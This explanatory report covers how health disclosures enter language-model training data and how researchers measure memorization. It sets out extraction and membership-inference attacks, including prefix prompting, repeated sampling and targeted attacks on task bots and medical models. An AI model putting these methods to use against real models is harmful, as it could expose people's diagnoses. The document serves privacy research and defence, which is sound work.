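# Health Disclosures in AI Training Data: Memorization, De-identification, Opting Out and the Consent of Minors

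## How conversations and health records become training data

A health disclosure is anything a person reveals about their own or someone else's physical or mental health, whether in a chat, an online post or a medical record. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from very large collections of text that include health disclosures. People describe symptoms on public forums and confide in chatbots, and most chatbot makers train on conversations unless the user opts out. Hospitals and researchers also train medical models on patients' notes. Computer scientists ask whether a trained model retains these disclosures and whether a stranger could extract them, while lawyers and ethicists ask whether the people concerned, some of them children, agreed to this use.

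In an invented case, a 15-year-old tells a general-purpose chatbot, "I've started hurting myself again. The sertraline isn't helping and I'm scared someone at Corbel Lane will notice." Sertraline is an antidepressant and Corbel Lane is her school. She does not give her name.

### From the chat window to the training set

Her message begins as an ordinary record in a company's database. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, stores users' content on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and elsewhere. When a user deletes a chat, the company erases it within 30 days, unless it has already unlinked the chat from the account or must keep it for security or legal reasons. Google keeps saved Gemini activity for 18 months by default, according to the October 2026 version of its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. At this stage, no model has been trained on the girl's message.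 The record can still leak, such as through a break-in or a lawsuit. In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) separate such leaks from anything a model repeats, because the model is not directly involved.

People may read the message too. OpenAI's staff and contractors can open a chat to investigate abuse, help with a support request, handle a legal matter or, if the user has not opted out, improve its models. Google sends a subset of chats, detached from the user's account, to reviewers who judge whether Gemini's answer was poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest a better one. It keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes her activity. The girl's age would matter here, because Mireshghallah and Li recorded in 2025 that Google switched activity saving on by default for users aged 18 or over. If a reviewer rewrote the chatbot's answer to her, her message and the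 new answer would make a natural training example. Both companies ask users not to type anything they would not want a reviewer to see, but a 15-year-old in distress may well never have read that request.

Before training, companies try to de-identify the text, which means removing or replacing names and other identifiers so that it no longer points to a person. A chart from OpenAI (2025) describes the company separating conversations from accounts and filtering out identifying information. Outsiders can inspect one tool of this kind, the Privacy Filter, which OpenAI released on 22 April 2026, as Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) reported. It is a small model that marks eight kinds of text for masking:

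- names of private individuals
- addresses
- email addresses
- phone numbers
- web addresses
- dates
- account numbers
- secrets such as passwords

On a standard test set, the filter caught 98 percent of what it should have caught. But none of its categories covers a diagnosis, a medicine or a school, so the girl's message would probably pass through the public version unchanged. OpenAI uses an adapted version internally, which may behave differently. The company also warns that the filter "is not an anonymization tool" and can miss uncommon identifiers. It recommends human review for medical text.

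It is hard to judge how well AI companies remove personal details from training data. In an interview for ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026), Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, complained of "very little transparency" about what developers remove. Even with better software, a filter that deleted the health disclosure would leave little worth training on, because the disclosure is what the conversation is about. Masking can at best make the disclosure harder to link to the person who made it.

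A person or program then selects conversations for training. Companies usually use the data unless the person opts out. Consent in the ordinary sense requires more, because the person must understand what is proposed, be free to refuse, and say yes. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company further trains ChatGPT on conversations unless users opt out, and a parent can manage that setting on a linked teen account. Even after a user opts out, rating an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down can add the whole conversation to the training data. OpenAI does not say how many conversations it selects or what criteria it uses.

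Developers have reason to want these conversations because training on them can improve a model. According to *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), developers still rely mainly on material that experts write and rate to shape a model into an assistant. The paper proposes learning instead from users' own follow-up complaints and from "personas" that summarize a user's long history. A persona built from the girl's chats could easily include her illness. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) tried something similar with 14,000 interactions from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with older OpenAI models. Scores rose on every general test the researchers used. With a random, uncleaned sample, the models still followed instructions better but became slightly worse at mathematics and coding.

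### How a model can store a sentence

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and the code that uses them to predict text. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, throughout an enormous text collection. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early predictions are close to random. After each one, the training program compares it with the actual next word and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more probable. After training on millions of sentences, the model treats "right", "around" and "back" as plausible ways to fill the blank.

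Most words in the girl's message can be predicted from patterns shared by many other people's sentences, but "Corbel Lane" cannot. Nothing in general English usage links a fear of discovery to the name of one particular school, so the model can get better at predicting that name only by learning something about this message or others very like it. This is memorization, the storage in a model's parameters of information specific to particular training examples. Repetition makes it more likely. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) note in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* that clinicians often copy text from one note into the next, so the same facts about a patient can appear many times in the training data. However, earlier work found that models had also memorized text that appeared only once.

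Chats usually come in later, in post-training, which turns the raw predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the two main steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers written by humans or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model answers a prompt several times, a scoring system rates the answers, and training makes highly rated ones more likely. One ChatGPT update in April 2025 used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as part of the score. A click records almost nothing of what the girl wrote, but if her message is used as a prompt, its full text enters training.

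Leaving a personal detail out of the answers a model is trained to give does not reliably keep it out of the model. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models (trained them further on a smaller, specific collection) on German hospital documents and synthetic financial texts. People's names appeared in the input but never in the answer the model had to learn. They then tried to recover the names. Fine-tuning made more names recoverable in several smaller models but had no consistent effect in models of 8 to 12 billion parameters.

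Models can also reproduce text from post-training. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave openly downloadable models only the formatting that opens a user's turn and let them continue. The models produced questions and answers very close to items in their post-training data, and sometimes reproduced an item exactly. This happened even with data from reinforcement learning, which does not directly reward a model for repeating its prompts. The probability of some of those prompts rose a millionfold during reinforcement learning, from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, or one in a hundred thousand. A model can therefore partly memorize a sentence and still produce it so rarely that hardly anyone would see it.

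OpenAI states that its models "do not store or retain copies of the data they are trained on". This is right in the sense that there is no file inside the model with the girl's message in it. But a model's parameters can be enough to rebuild a text without such a file. The company evidently takes that possibility seriously, because it removes duplicates "to reduce the risk of repeating training data". Barbero and colleagues measure whether training data can be extracted from a model, and decline to say whether the model "contains" it.

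If a model wrote the girl's sentence word for word, or nearly so, that would be regurgitation. If it wrote that a pupil at Corbel Lane takes an antidepressant and self-harms, that would be semantic leakage, which means disclosing a fact from the training data without the original wording. A test that looks only for matching strings can miss semantic leakage entirely. Someone who typed the first half of her message to see whether the model would finish it would be attempting an extraction attack, which means querying a model to recover training text or facts.

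### Three routes into training

The girl's message would be collected as chat data. If she had posted the same words on an open forum, they could have entered pre-training instead, since OpenAI lists public forums and posts among its sources. Developers clean web text before using it, often lightly. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), the makers of FineWeb-2, a multilingual collection of about 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), mask email and public IP addresses, but names and phone numbers may remain. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) finds that the makers of pre-training collections have largely ignored such filtering. Those who do filter tend to use simple pattern matching, because running a model over so much text costs too much. OpenAI's chart shows a custom-built tool masking personal information before training, which suggests that a rich developer can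 now do more.

Personal information can remain in training data after cleaning. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, a public set of 12.8 billion captioned images. They found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 of the images showed people's résumés. They also describe a person who found their own medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of the same kind, and asked for them to be removed. One of the dataset's makers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

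Patient records can also become training data, even when the patients have never used a chatbot. Ronaghi and colleagues further trained a general 9-billion-parameter model on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of small family practices in the United States. The notes still included names. When prompted with a patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice location, the model reproduced text from its training notes in 95.9 percent of its outputs. When given only facts an acquaintance might know, such as age, occupation and number of children, it reproduced very little and did no better than chance at revealing sensitive diagnoses. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026), however, tested another model trained on health records and found no reliable reconstruction of individual patients.

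| Route | Stage of training | Evidence that concerns it | Why it may not carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Pre-training | Audits of scraped collections, such as that of Hong and colleagues; extraction tests on general-purpose models | Popular pages recur many times; a private chat may occur once |
| Users' chats | Mostly post-training | Company policies; leaks of stored chats; user surveys; tests on open models, such as those of Barbero and colleagues | Companies keep their selection and filtering private; the open-model tests did not target health chats |
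| Patient records | Further training of a medical model | Tests by Ronaghi and colleagues and Szep and colleagues | Notes follow templates, repeat themselves and may carry names |

The 95.9 percent figure therefore can't be used as an estimate for the girl, whose message carried no name or date of birth and was not one of a dozen near-identical notes. Barbero and colleagues studied post-training, which is closer to her situation, but their method requires control over formatting that users of commercial chatbots normally don't have. Surveys of what teenagers tell chatbots and studies of whether adolescents can consent to this use of their words are also relevant to the chat route, but they can't show whether a model stored anything.

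### Four questions about the same message

Arguments about chatbots and privacy often confuse four questions: whether a company collected the data, whether it trained on them, whether the model stored them, and whether anyone can extract them. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. The company collected the girl's message when she sent it. Whether it trained on the message depends on her settings and on how the company selects training data, which outsiders cannot observe. Whether the model stored the message depends on how often the text recurred, how large the model was and how the training ran. Whether someone can extract it depends on what they already know and what the service lets them type. Hong and colleagues note that personal information in a training set of web data will not necessarily leak from a model.

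In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) surveyed 211 British chatbot users. Many believed that deleting their data or opting out would make a model unlearn what it had already taken in. Deletion affects the company's database, but it doesn't change the parameters of a model that has already trained on the data.

A model can correctly disclose a person's diagnosis without having memorized it. Given a prompt about a teenager who takes sertraline, it may answer "depression" because the drug is used to treat depression, even if nothing she wrote was in its training data. To separate inference from memorization, Ronaghi and colleagues compared patients whose notes were in the training data with similar patients whose notes were not. If the model reveals diagnoses equally well for both groups, it is inferring them from the prompt. Only a better result for the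 patients in the training data suggests memorization.

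## How memorization is measured, and experiments with planted text

A model that correctly names someone's illness may have stored the fact or inferred it. The surest way to tell which is to test the model on a made-up fact, called a canary, planted in its training data. If a researcher plants a random number and the trained model gives it a higher probability than any other number of the same length, the model almost certainly learned it from that data. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method by adding one sentence with a social security number to a collection of financial news. The trained model could then complete the number from its first few digits.

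### Ranking a planted secret

Exposure measures how far training has pushed a planted secret up the list of alternatives. The researcher computes the probability that the trained model gives to every possible value of the secret, sorts the values from most to least probable, and looks up the rank of the true one:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

A planted six-digit number is one of a million candidates. If it ranks first, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 20 bits. At rank 1,000, the exposure is about 10 bits. A number the model has not learned will rank near the middle on average, and rank 500,000 gives 1 bit. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses needed by someone working down the list.

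*Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) points out that exposure only compares the candidate secrets with one another. A secret can therefore rank first and still never appear in an answer, because different text may be more probable than all the candidates.

The scale also depends on the number of candidates. A diagnosis from a list of 50 can score at most 5.6 bits, even if the model ranks it first and reveals it outright. Exposure works best when all candidates were about equally probable before training. "Depression" would rank high after a sentence about sertraline even in a model that had never seen the patient's words, so a random code makes a better canary than a diagnosis.

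### Completing a real passage

Ordinary training data contain no planted codes, so researchers usually test whether a model can finish a real passage. They split the passage into a prefix *a* and a suffix *b*, give the model the prefix, and take the most probable next token at every step. The passage is discoverably extractable if

model(*a*) = *b*

with every token correct. According to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), this is the standard measure in research and in the reports that companies publish with new frontier models. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, applied it to 10,000 passages from the emails of the energy company Enron, which form part of the training data of the open Pythia models. Prefix and suffix had 50 tokens each. The Pythia model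 with 2.8 billion parameters completed 1.3 percent of the passages, or about 130.

In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) explains that researchers normally require a matching suffix of at least 50 tokens, roughly 37 words. A shorter match may be a common phrase, or the prompt may have made it easy to guess. This minimum suits books better than short private messages. The invented 15-year-old's message about self-harm, sertraline and her school has 18 words, so a model could reproduce all of it and still fall short of the minimum.

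The test can also miss text because it makes only one attempt. Chatbots usually pick the next token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. If *p* is the probability that one attempt produces the suffix, the probability that *n* attempts produce it at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A text that a model has a 0.001 chance of producing on each attempt will almost certainly not appear on the first try, but the chance that it appears at least once in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Barbero and colleagues saw the probability of training prompts rise to one in 100,000. At that probability, a prompt would need about 69,000 attempts to have an even chance of appearing at least once.

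In one of Hayes and colleagues' examples, the model had a 16.2 percent chance of producing the true suffix, but the one-attempt test missed it because one token in the suffix was only the second most probable at its position. When they counted every passage that repeated sampling could eventually produce, the rate rose from 1.3 to 9.04 percent for the 2.8-billion-parameter model and from 3.07 to 16.07 percent for a 12-billion-parameter model.

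With enough attempts, a model might produce almost any text by luck, so the researchers repeated the test with emails the model had never seen. Within 500,000 attempts, 4.4 percent of the training passages had a 90 percent chance of appearing, compared with 0.3 percent of the unseen emails. Luck therefore explains very little of the result. But few people will send the same prompt half a million times, and almost no passage was close to certain to appear within ten attempts. Limiting the number of queries therefore gives partial protection.

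Both versions of the test start from the true prefix, so someone who wanted to extract the girl's message this way would already need to know how it began.

### Recognizing training data

Membership inference tests only whether a given text or person was in the training data, but that alone can disclose health information. If an addiction clinic trained a model on its patients' notes, anyone who could show that a person's notes were in the training data would learn that the person had been a patient.

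The simplest attack uses the model's loss, which is its average prediction error on a text. For a text of *n* tokens,

loss = −(1/*n*) × the sum of log(probability of each token, given the tokens before it)

Models tend to predict their training texts slightly better than similar texts they were not trained on, so an attacker guesses that a text with a low loss was in the training data.

Researchers often summarize the performance of such an attack by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the attack gives a randomly chosen member of the training data a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Suppose two members score 9 and 4, and two non-members score 6 and 2. The member has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.0.

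An AUROC near 0.5 can hide a few badly exposed people. Imagine 1,000 members, of whom 50 score higher than every non-member while the other 950 have random scores. The AUROC is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.525, which looks like chance. Yet the attacker can identify those 50 people without a single mistake. A better figure for privacy is the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate:

true-positive rate = members flagged ÷ all members

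false-positive rate = non-members flagged ÷ all non-members

The researcher sets the threshold so strictly that the attack flags, say, only one non-member in 1,000, and then measures the share of members it still flags. In the example, this share, called the true-positive rate, is at least 5 percent even with no false positives.

### Why rare facts are a hard case

The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman's long-tail argument explains why we should not expect training to skip facts such as the name of a girl's school, even though they help to predict almost nothing else. Real data contain a few very common patterns and many rare ones, each of the rare ones with perhaps one or two examples. If an unusual skin disease appears once in the training data and again when someone uses the model, a model that has stored the first case will do better on the second.

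During training, however, nothing marks that case as useful and the school's name as useless. Both are rare, and the model cannot predict either from general patterns. A training method with the best possible accuracy on rare cases will therefore store some facts that are useless and private. For the same reason, differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on how much one record can change a model, can reduce accuracy somewhat.

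Rare facts are also the clearest evidence of memorization, because a model is unlikely to have learned them any other way. Researchers need experiments to find how many times a fact must appear in the training data before a model memorizes it, because the long-tail argument does not predict this.

### Hubble: repetition, dilution and timing

Most experiments with planted text use small models or add the text late, during fine-tuning. *HUBBLE* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) planted text during pre-training, and the whole project used about 200,000 hours of GPU computing. Its eight core models cover every combination of two sizes (1 or 8 billion parameters), two amounts of training data (100 or 500 billion tokens) and two kinds of data ("standard" web text, or a "perturbed" version of the same text with planted passages).

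The planted private text came in three forms. The researchers generated biographies of fictional people from a template, with details such as a birthplace, birth date, university, occupation and email address. They took short biographies of real applicants from cases at the European Court of Human Rights. They used chats in which pairs of crowdworkers had played assigned characters, renaming the first speaker "chatbot" and giving the second a random username. They planted each passage 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, choosing the number at random.

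Because of this random assignment, passages with 64 copies and passages with none should not differ in any other systematic way. If the model does better on the copied passages, the copies are the cause. The researchers removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the planted passages to keep the copy counts correct. All the planted text, including book passages and test questions for other experiments, made up 0.08 percent of the smaller collection.

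The AUROC values below are for the simple loss attack on the fictional biographies, using models trained on 500 billion tokens. The model in the last column is a control that never saw the biographies.

| Copies in training | 8 billion parameters | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion, standard data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
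| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

A biography that appeared once is nearly impossible to tell from one that never appeared, and the best of the four attacks reached only 0.57. By 64 copies, the attack on the larger model makes almost no mistakes. The larger model also needs fewer copies than the smaller one to reach the same score. For someone who wrote something once, the top row is reassuring on average, but a few individuals could still be exposed.

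Attackers extracted facts more easily when they already knew a lot about the person. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, 16 copies were enough for close to 100 percent accuracy when the attacker supplied all of a biography except the detail they wanted. Accuracy fell sharply when the attacker had only a name. Ronaghi and colleagues found much the same with their medical model. Not every correct answer came from memorization, since even the standard models often guessed a fictional person's nationality correctly from the name.

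The chats tested semantic leakage. The training data included the characters' conversations but not their descriptions, such as a blonde dancer who hates country music. Given a username and ten descriptions, the models chose the right description about as often as chance. Given a description and ten usernames, their best result was 34 percent, for chats with 64 copies, against 10 percent by chance. So a model can sometimes connect an account to a person the attacker already knows something about, but the effect is weak even after many repetitions. Wei and colleagues regard all these figures as lower limits, because better prompts might extract more.

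The same number of copies had less effect in a larger training set. On nearly every test, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than the same model trained on 100 billion. The researchers call this dilution and conclude that memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to the rest of the training data. Sixteen copies in 100 billion tokens is the same density as 2,400 copies in the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for its Llama 3 models. But 2,400 copies is not a safe limit for commercial models, because they can be far larger than 8 billion parameters and larger models memorize at lower densities.

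To study timing, the researchers trained six more models with 1 billion parameters and planted the passages in only one half or one quarter of the training. When the passages appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them. Snapshots from earlier in training show that memorization rose while the passages kept appearing and faded after they stopped. When the passages appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when they were spread throughout training. The researchers therefore advise developers to put sensitive text early in training and to dilute it.

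Neither piece of advice helps much with chats that a company uses in post-training, which comes last and usually involves far less text. But text seen late in training is not always the most exposed. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned an open 20-billion-parameter model on data that included planted codes, each repeated eight times either early or late in the run. When the learning rate (the size of each training step) was constant, placing codes late rather than early raised their typical exposure from 3.7 bits to the maximum of 13.3. When the learning rate shrank towards the end, as is common, late placement lowered typical exposure from 8.8 bits to 1.3.

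### Repetition with small changes

Hubble's copies were mostly exact, whereas people who describe the same problem more than once word it differently each time. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) measured how much near-duplicates contribute to memorization. They planted sequences of about 100 tokens in a set of books, fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them, and ran a membership inference attack. The attack's AUROC was 0.90 with ten exact copies and 0.59 with one.

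They then changed four tokens in each repeat, and the AUROC fell only to 0.87, so the near-duplicates kept about 90 percent of the advantage that exact copies had over a single copy. With 32 tokens changed, about a third of the text, the AUROC was 0.68 and close to 30 percent of the advantage remained. The researchers published further work in *Nature Communications* in January 2026. According to Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), near-duplicates with 10 percent of the text changed keep 60 to 80 percent of the effect.

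This weakens deduplication, a common safeguard that developers use partly to protect privacy. Many deduplication programs delete only exact repeats of 50 tokens or more, so they miss a copied paragraph with a few changes scattered through it. In The Pile, a public training collection used by many researchers, almost 30 percent of the duplicated sequences that Shilov and colleagues examined also had a near-duplicate with at most four changed tokens. Earlier studies that counted only exact copies will have underestimated how often the model was trained on some of their texts.

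Rewording can make facts easier to extract. Wei and colleagues trained another pair of models on paraphrases of the fictional biographies. An attacker who knew everything except one detail did slightly worse, with 89 percent accuracy instead of 100. But an attacker who had only the name did better against the larger paraphrase model than against the original, at least for biographies with many copies. A model seems to learn the facts from varied copies, and a string of words from exact ones. If the girl describes her self-harm to a chatbot every week for three months, a duplicate filter may find nothing to remove, but the model could still learn the facts from a dozen versions.

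### Planted secrets in chat-style training

During supervised fine-tuning, the training program usually scores the model only on the answer, which the model predicts from the user's message. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore compared two kinds of canary, both with a four-digit code in the answer the model had to learn. In one kind the code also appeared in the user's message, and in the other they blacked it out there.

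The 20-billion-parameter model was trained on these canaries, mixed in with ordinary customer questions to a bank. When the code was visible in the message, typical exposure stayed below 1.2 bits even after 64 repetitions, but when the code was blacked out, it reached the maximum of 13.3 bits within 16 repetitions. The model trained with visible codes had learned to copy the code from the message, and when the researchers put in a different code, it repeated the new one every time.

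If a chatbot's reply repeats "Corbel Lane" from the girl's message, training on that exchange should leave little trace of the name. A filter that masks the school in her message but misses it in the reply could increase the risk, because the model can then reduce its error only by learning which school belongs to the rest of the story. No one has tested this with real chats. Text in the input is not perfectly safe either, since Szep and colleagues recovered names that had appeared only there.

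Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, attacked a more practical system, the task bot, which is a chatbot for a narrow job such as booking a table or a train. After each message, a task bot writes a structured summary of what the user wants, such as Spanish food at seven for three people. Without planting any text, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a public set of 8,438 such dialogues and checked its output against the summaries in the training data.

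In the untargeted attack, the researchers gave the model only the phrase that normally opens a summary. In the targeted attack, they also supplied part of a real summary, as if the attacker knew some of a person's travel plans. They ranked the outputs by how likely each was to come from the training data and kept the top 100.

| Attack | Correct summaries | Correct single values, such as a name |
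|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, existing ranking methods | 26% | 67% |
| Untargeted, the researchers' own ranking | 42% | 76% |
| Targeted, the researchers' own ranking | over 70% | 100% |

These percentages are shares of the attacker's 100 best guesses, not of the training data. Ten thousand ordinary attempts without ranking produced 336 different correct summaries. A summary counted as correct even if it matched only part of a real one, so "train, Friday, two people" was a success although it could describe thousands of travelers. The attack also requires access to the model's word probabilities, which many services hide.

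More usefully, Zhang and colleagues found that short, early details were the easiest to extract because they were repeated in the training data. The bot updates its summary after every message, so a request made at the start of a ten-turn dialogue appears in the data ten times. A company that trained a chatbot on every reply in a long conversation would similarly repeat the user's opening message, although as input and not as text to predict.

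### From planted text to real disclosures

In experiments with planted text, researchers choose the number of copies, so they can show that more copies cause more memorization and estimate how much more. But the estimates depend on what else is in the data. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that codes planted twice in the training data of a 1.7-billion-parameter model were clearly detectable when other codes appeared up to 64 times. When every code appeared only twice, exposure fell to the level of chance.

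Wei and colleagues looked for such interference in Hubble and found little, but they compared whole categories, such as private text with copyrighted text, and did not test whether the biographies affected each other. All the fictional biographies share one template, and the perturbed models gave a higher probability even to biographies that were not in their training data. The heavily repeated biographies may therefore have made those with one or four copies easier to learn. Real health disclosures share no template, though many follow familiar forms, and it is unclear which way that would shift the result.

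The larger obstacle is that commercial training sets are secret. Outsiders can't place the girl's story in Hubble's table without knowing how many versions of it entered training, at what stage, and among how much other text. The companies could run the experiment themselves by planting canaries among real chats before training. Google reported a test with planted canaries for PaLM 2, an older model. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing with the secret visible, hidden and replaced, and at several points in training, because a low risk under one set-up is weak evidence of a low risk under another.

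## Extraction tests on models trained on patient records

AI companies keep their chat data private, but researchers who train a model on hospital notes have real health disclosures and know exactly what went into the model. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of this kind in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* They trained BERT, a model that fills in missing words, on MIMIC-III, a research collection of notes from intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. The notes come without names, so the researchers inserted invented ones, then tried to make the model link names to illnesses. Its answers were no better than guesses based on how common each illness was.

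BERT fills in missing words and does not write continuous text. Lehman and colleagues warned that models built to generate text might leak more, and later tests have supported their warning.

### Six levels of attacker knowledge

Ronaghi and colleagues ran the most detailed of these tests, on a Qwen3.5-9B model they had trained on family practice notes. They trained it with three passes through 378,035 notes from 192 practices in 44 US states.

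The researchers then considered six hypothetical attackers. The weakest knows what a casual acquaintance might know: the patient's age, gender, marital status, occupation and number of children. A second also knows the patient's name, and a third, perhaps a pharmacist or a relative, has part of the medication list as well. A fourth has the details on an appointment reminder, which are the patient's name, date of birth, date of last visit, doctor and practice location. Billing staff and people in the same household often see these. The two strongest attackers have the appointment details and a leaked part of the latest note. One has only the reason for the visit, and the other also has the account of the illness that follows it.

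For each attacker, the researchers put the facts that attacker knew into a prompt and let the model write a clinical note of up to 1,000 tokens. A secure copy of OpenAI's GPT-5 then judged whether the note disclosed a particular diagnosis. The six diagnoses tested were depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, abortion and HIV. To keep the prompts from giving away the diagnosis, the researchers deleted medicines that pointed to it and left out patients whose leaked text mentioned it.

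GPT-5 had marked 1,084 outputs as disclosing a diagnosis solely because they mentioned symptoms, and a human reviewer reversed 890 of those verdicts. The AUROC values below, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect, include the corrections.

| What the attacker knows | Abortion | HIV | Depression | Mean of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public facts | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Public facts and name | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
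| Public facts, name and some medicines | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Appointment details | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Appointment details and reason for visit | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| The same and account of the illness | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Someone who has a patient's appointment reminder can use this model to learn a great deal about whether the patient has had an abortion or has HIV, but an acquaintance can learn almost nothing. Also having leaked text from the patient's note did not help further on average. Guesses about depression were close to chance in every case. About half the patients in the training data had depression, and three-quarters of all outputs mentioned it in some way, so a mention is weak evidence that a particular patient has it.

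The jump at the appointment details may be partly due to those prompts looking more like the model's training text. They reproduced the opening of a real note in the practices' own template, whereas the prompts for the weaker attackers listed some facts and ended with the words "patient note:". If this resemblance helped the model recall more, a real attacker would also need to know, or guess, how the notes were laid out.

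### Patients inside and outside the training data

To measure how many of these disclosures were guesswork, Ronaghi and colleagues chose 400 patients for each diagnosis. Half had notes in the training data. In each half, about 100 patients had the diagnosis and 100 did not. The groups were similar in age, sex and number of notes, although the HIV groups differed somewhat in sex.

With public facts alone, the model did equally well for patients inside and outside the training data, so its answers were only guesses. Adding the name and medicines made almost no difference. With the appointment details, the mean AUROC was 0.22 higher for patients in the training data. The gap was 0.29 for abortion and 0.32 for HIV, which puts the HIV AUROC at about 0.50, or chance, for patients outside the training data. Memorization is the only plausible explanation for a gap that large.

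Given the appointment details, the model also copied at least 30 consecutive tokens from the patient's notes in 95.9 percent of its outputs. These outputs drew on an average of 2.8 notes, and more than a quarter of the copied passages combined text from several notes. The details of one appointment could therefore bring up text from years of a patient's care.

Much of that text is harmless, however. Templates, such as "negative for chest pain, shortness of breath", accounted for 36 percent of the copied tokens, and for nearly 90 percent in the section where doctors run through symptoms organ by organ. Forty-five percent of the copied passages also appeared in other patients' notes, and about one in twenty appeared in the notes of more than 8,000 patients. A test that counts every match as a privacy breach will exaggerate the harm. But most of what the model copied from the medical history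 sections was both revealing and unique to the patient. More than a third of the revealing, unique passages appeared in several of the patient's own notes, probably because doctors had copied them from one note to the next.

Several of the researchers' choices made leakage more likely. They left names in the notes, which gave the attacker something to search by. They trained only on patients with at least one of the six diagnoses, to see how bad the harm could get. They also tested the model after its third pass through the notes, when its error on other patients' notes had risen from 0.409 to 0.447. Rising error on unseen text is a common sign that a model is memorizing its training data more than learning from it, so a developer who stopped after one pass would probably see less leakage.

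The researchers also did not train the model to be a chatbot, which might have made it less likely to reproduce notes or more likely to answer questions about a named patient. Only 0.1 percent of the patients were under 18, so the study offers almost no direct evidence about adolescents' records.

### Why a good AUROC can still mean many false accusations

An attacker, or an employer who buys the attacker's list, cannot tell from AUROC how many of the people on the list really have the condition, because that depends heavily on how common the condition is.

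In this example, which uses invented figures, an attack detects 70 percent of the people who have HIV (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95 percent of those who do not (its specificity). A yes-or-no test with these rates has an AUROC of 0.825, about the same as the real attack on HIV status. Suppose someone runs the attack on two groups of 10,000 people.

| Invented example | Half have HIV | 0.4 percent have HIV |
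|---|---|---|
| People with HIV | 5,000 | 40 |
| Correctly flagged (70 percent) | 3,500 | 28 |
| People without HIV | 5,000 | 9,960 |
| Wrongly flagged (5 percent) | 250 | 498 |
| Share of flagged people who have HIV | 93 percent | 5 percent |

The attack has the same AUROC in both groups, but about 19 of every 20 people it flags as having HIV in the second group do not have it. Those people could still lose a job or a relationship because they were flagged.

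About half of the patients in Ronaghi and colleagues' test had the diagnosis in question, whereas in the full training data about 1 percent had HIV and 8 percent had a record of an abortion. When given the appointment details, the model disclosed only correct HIV diagnoses, but the test included only about 110 patients in the training data who did not have HIV. Zero errors among 110 people is compatible with a true error rate of almost 3 percent. Among 10,000 patients of whom 100 have HIV, that rate would mean about 270 people were wrongly identified as having it. The study is too small to show whether an attacker who searched the whole patient list would be nearly always right or usually wrong.

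The AUROC covers only outputs that clearly stated whether the patient had the diagnosis, which for abortion meant 76 of the 200 patients in the training data. The model made such a statement for roughly 64 of the 100 or so patients who had had an abortion, but for only 12 of the others. Whether the model mentions abortion at all is therefore a strong clue that an attacker could use, and the AUROC doesn't capture it.

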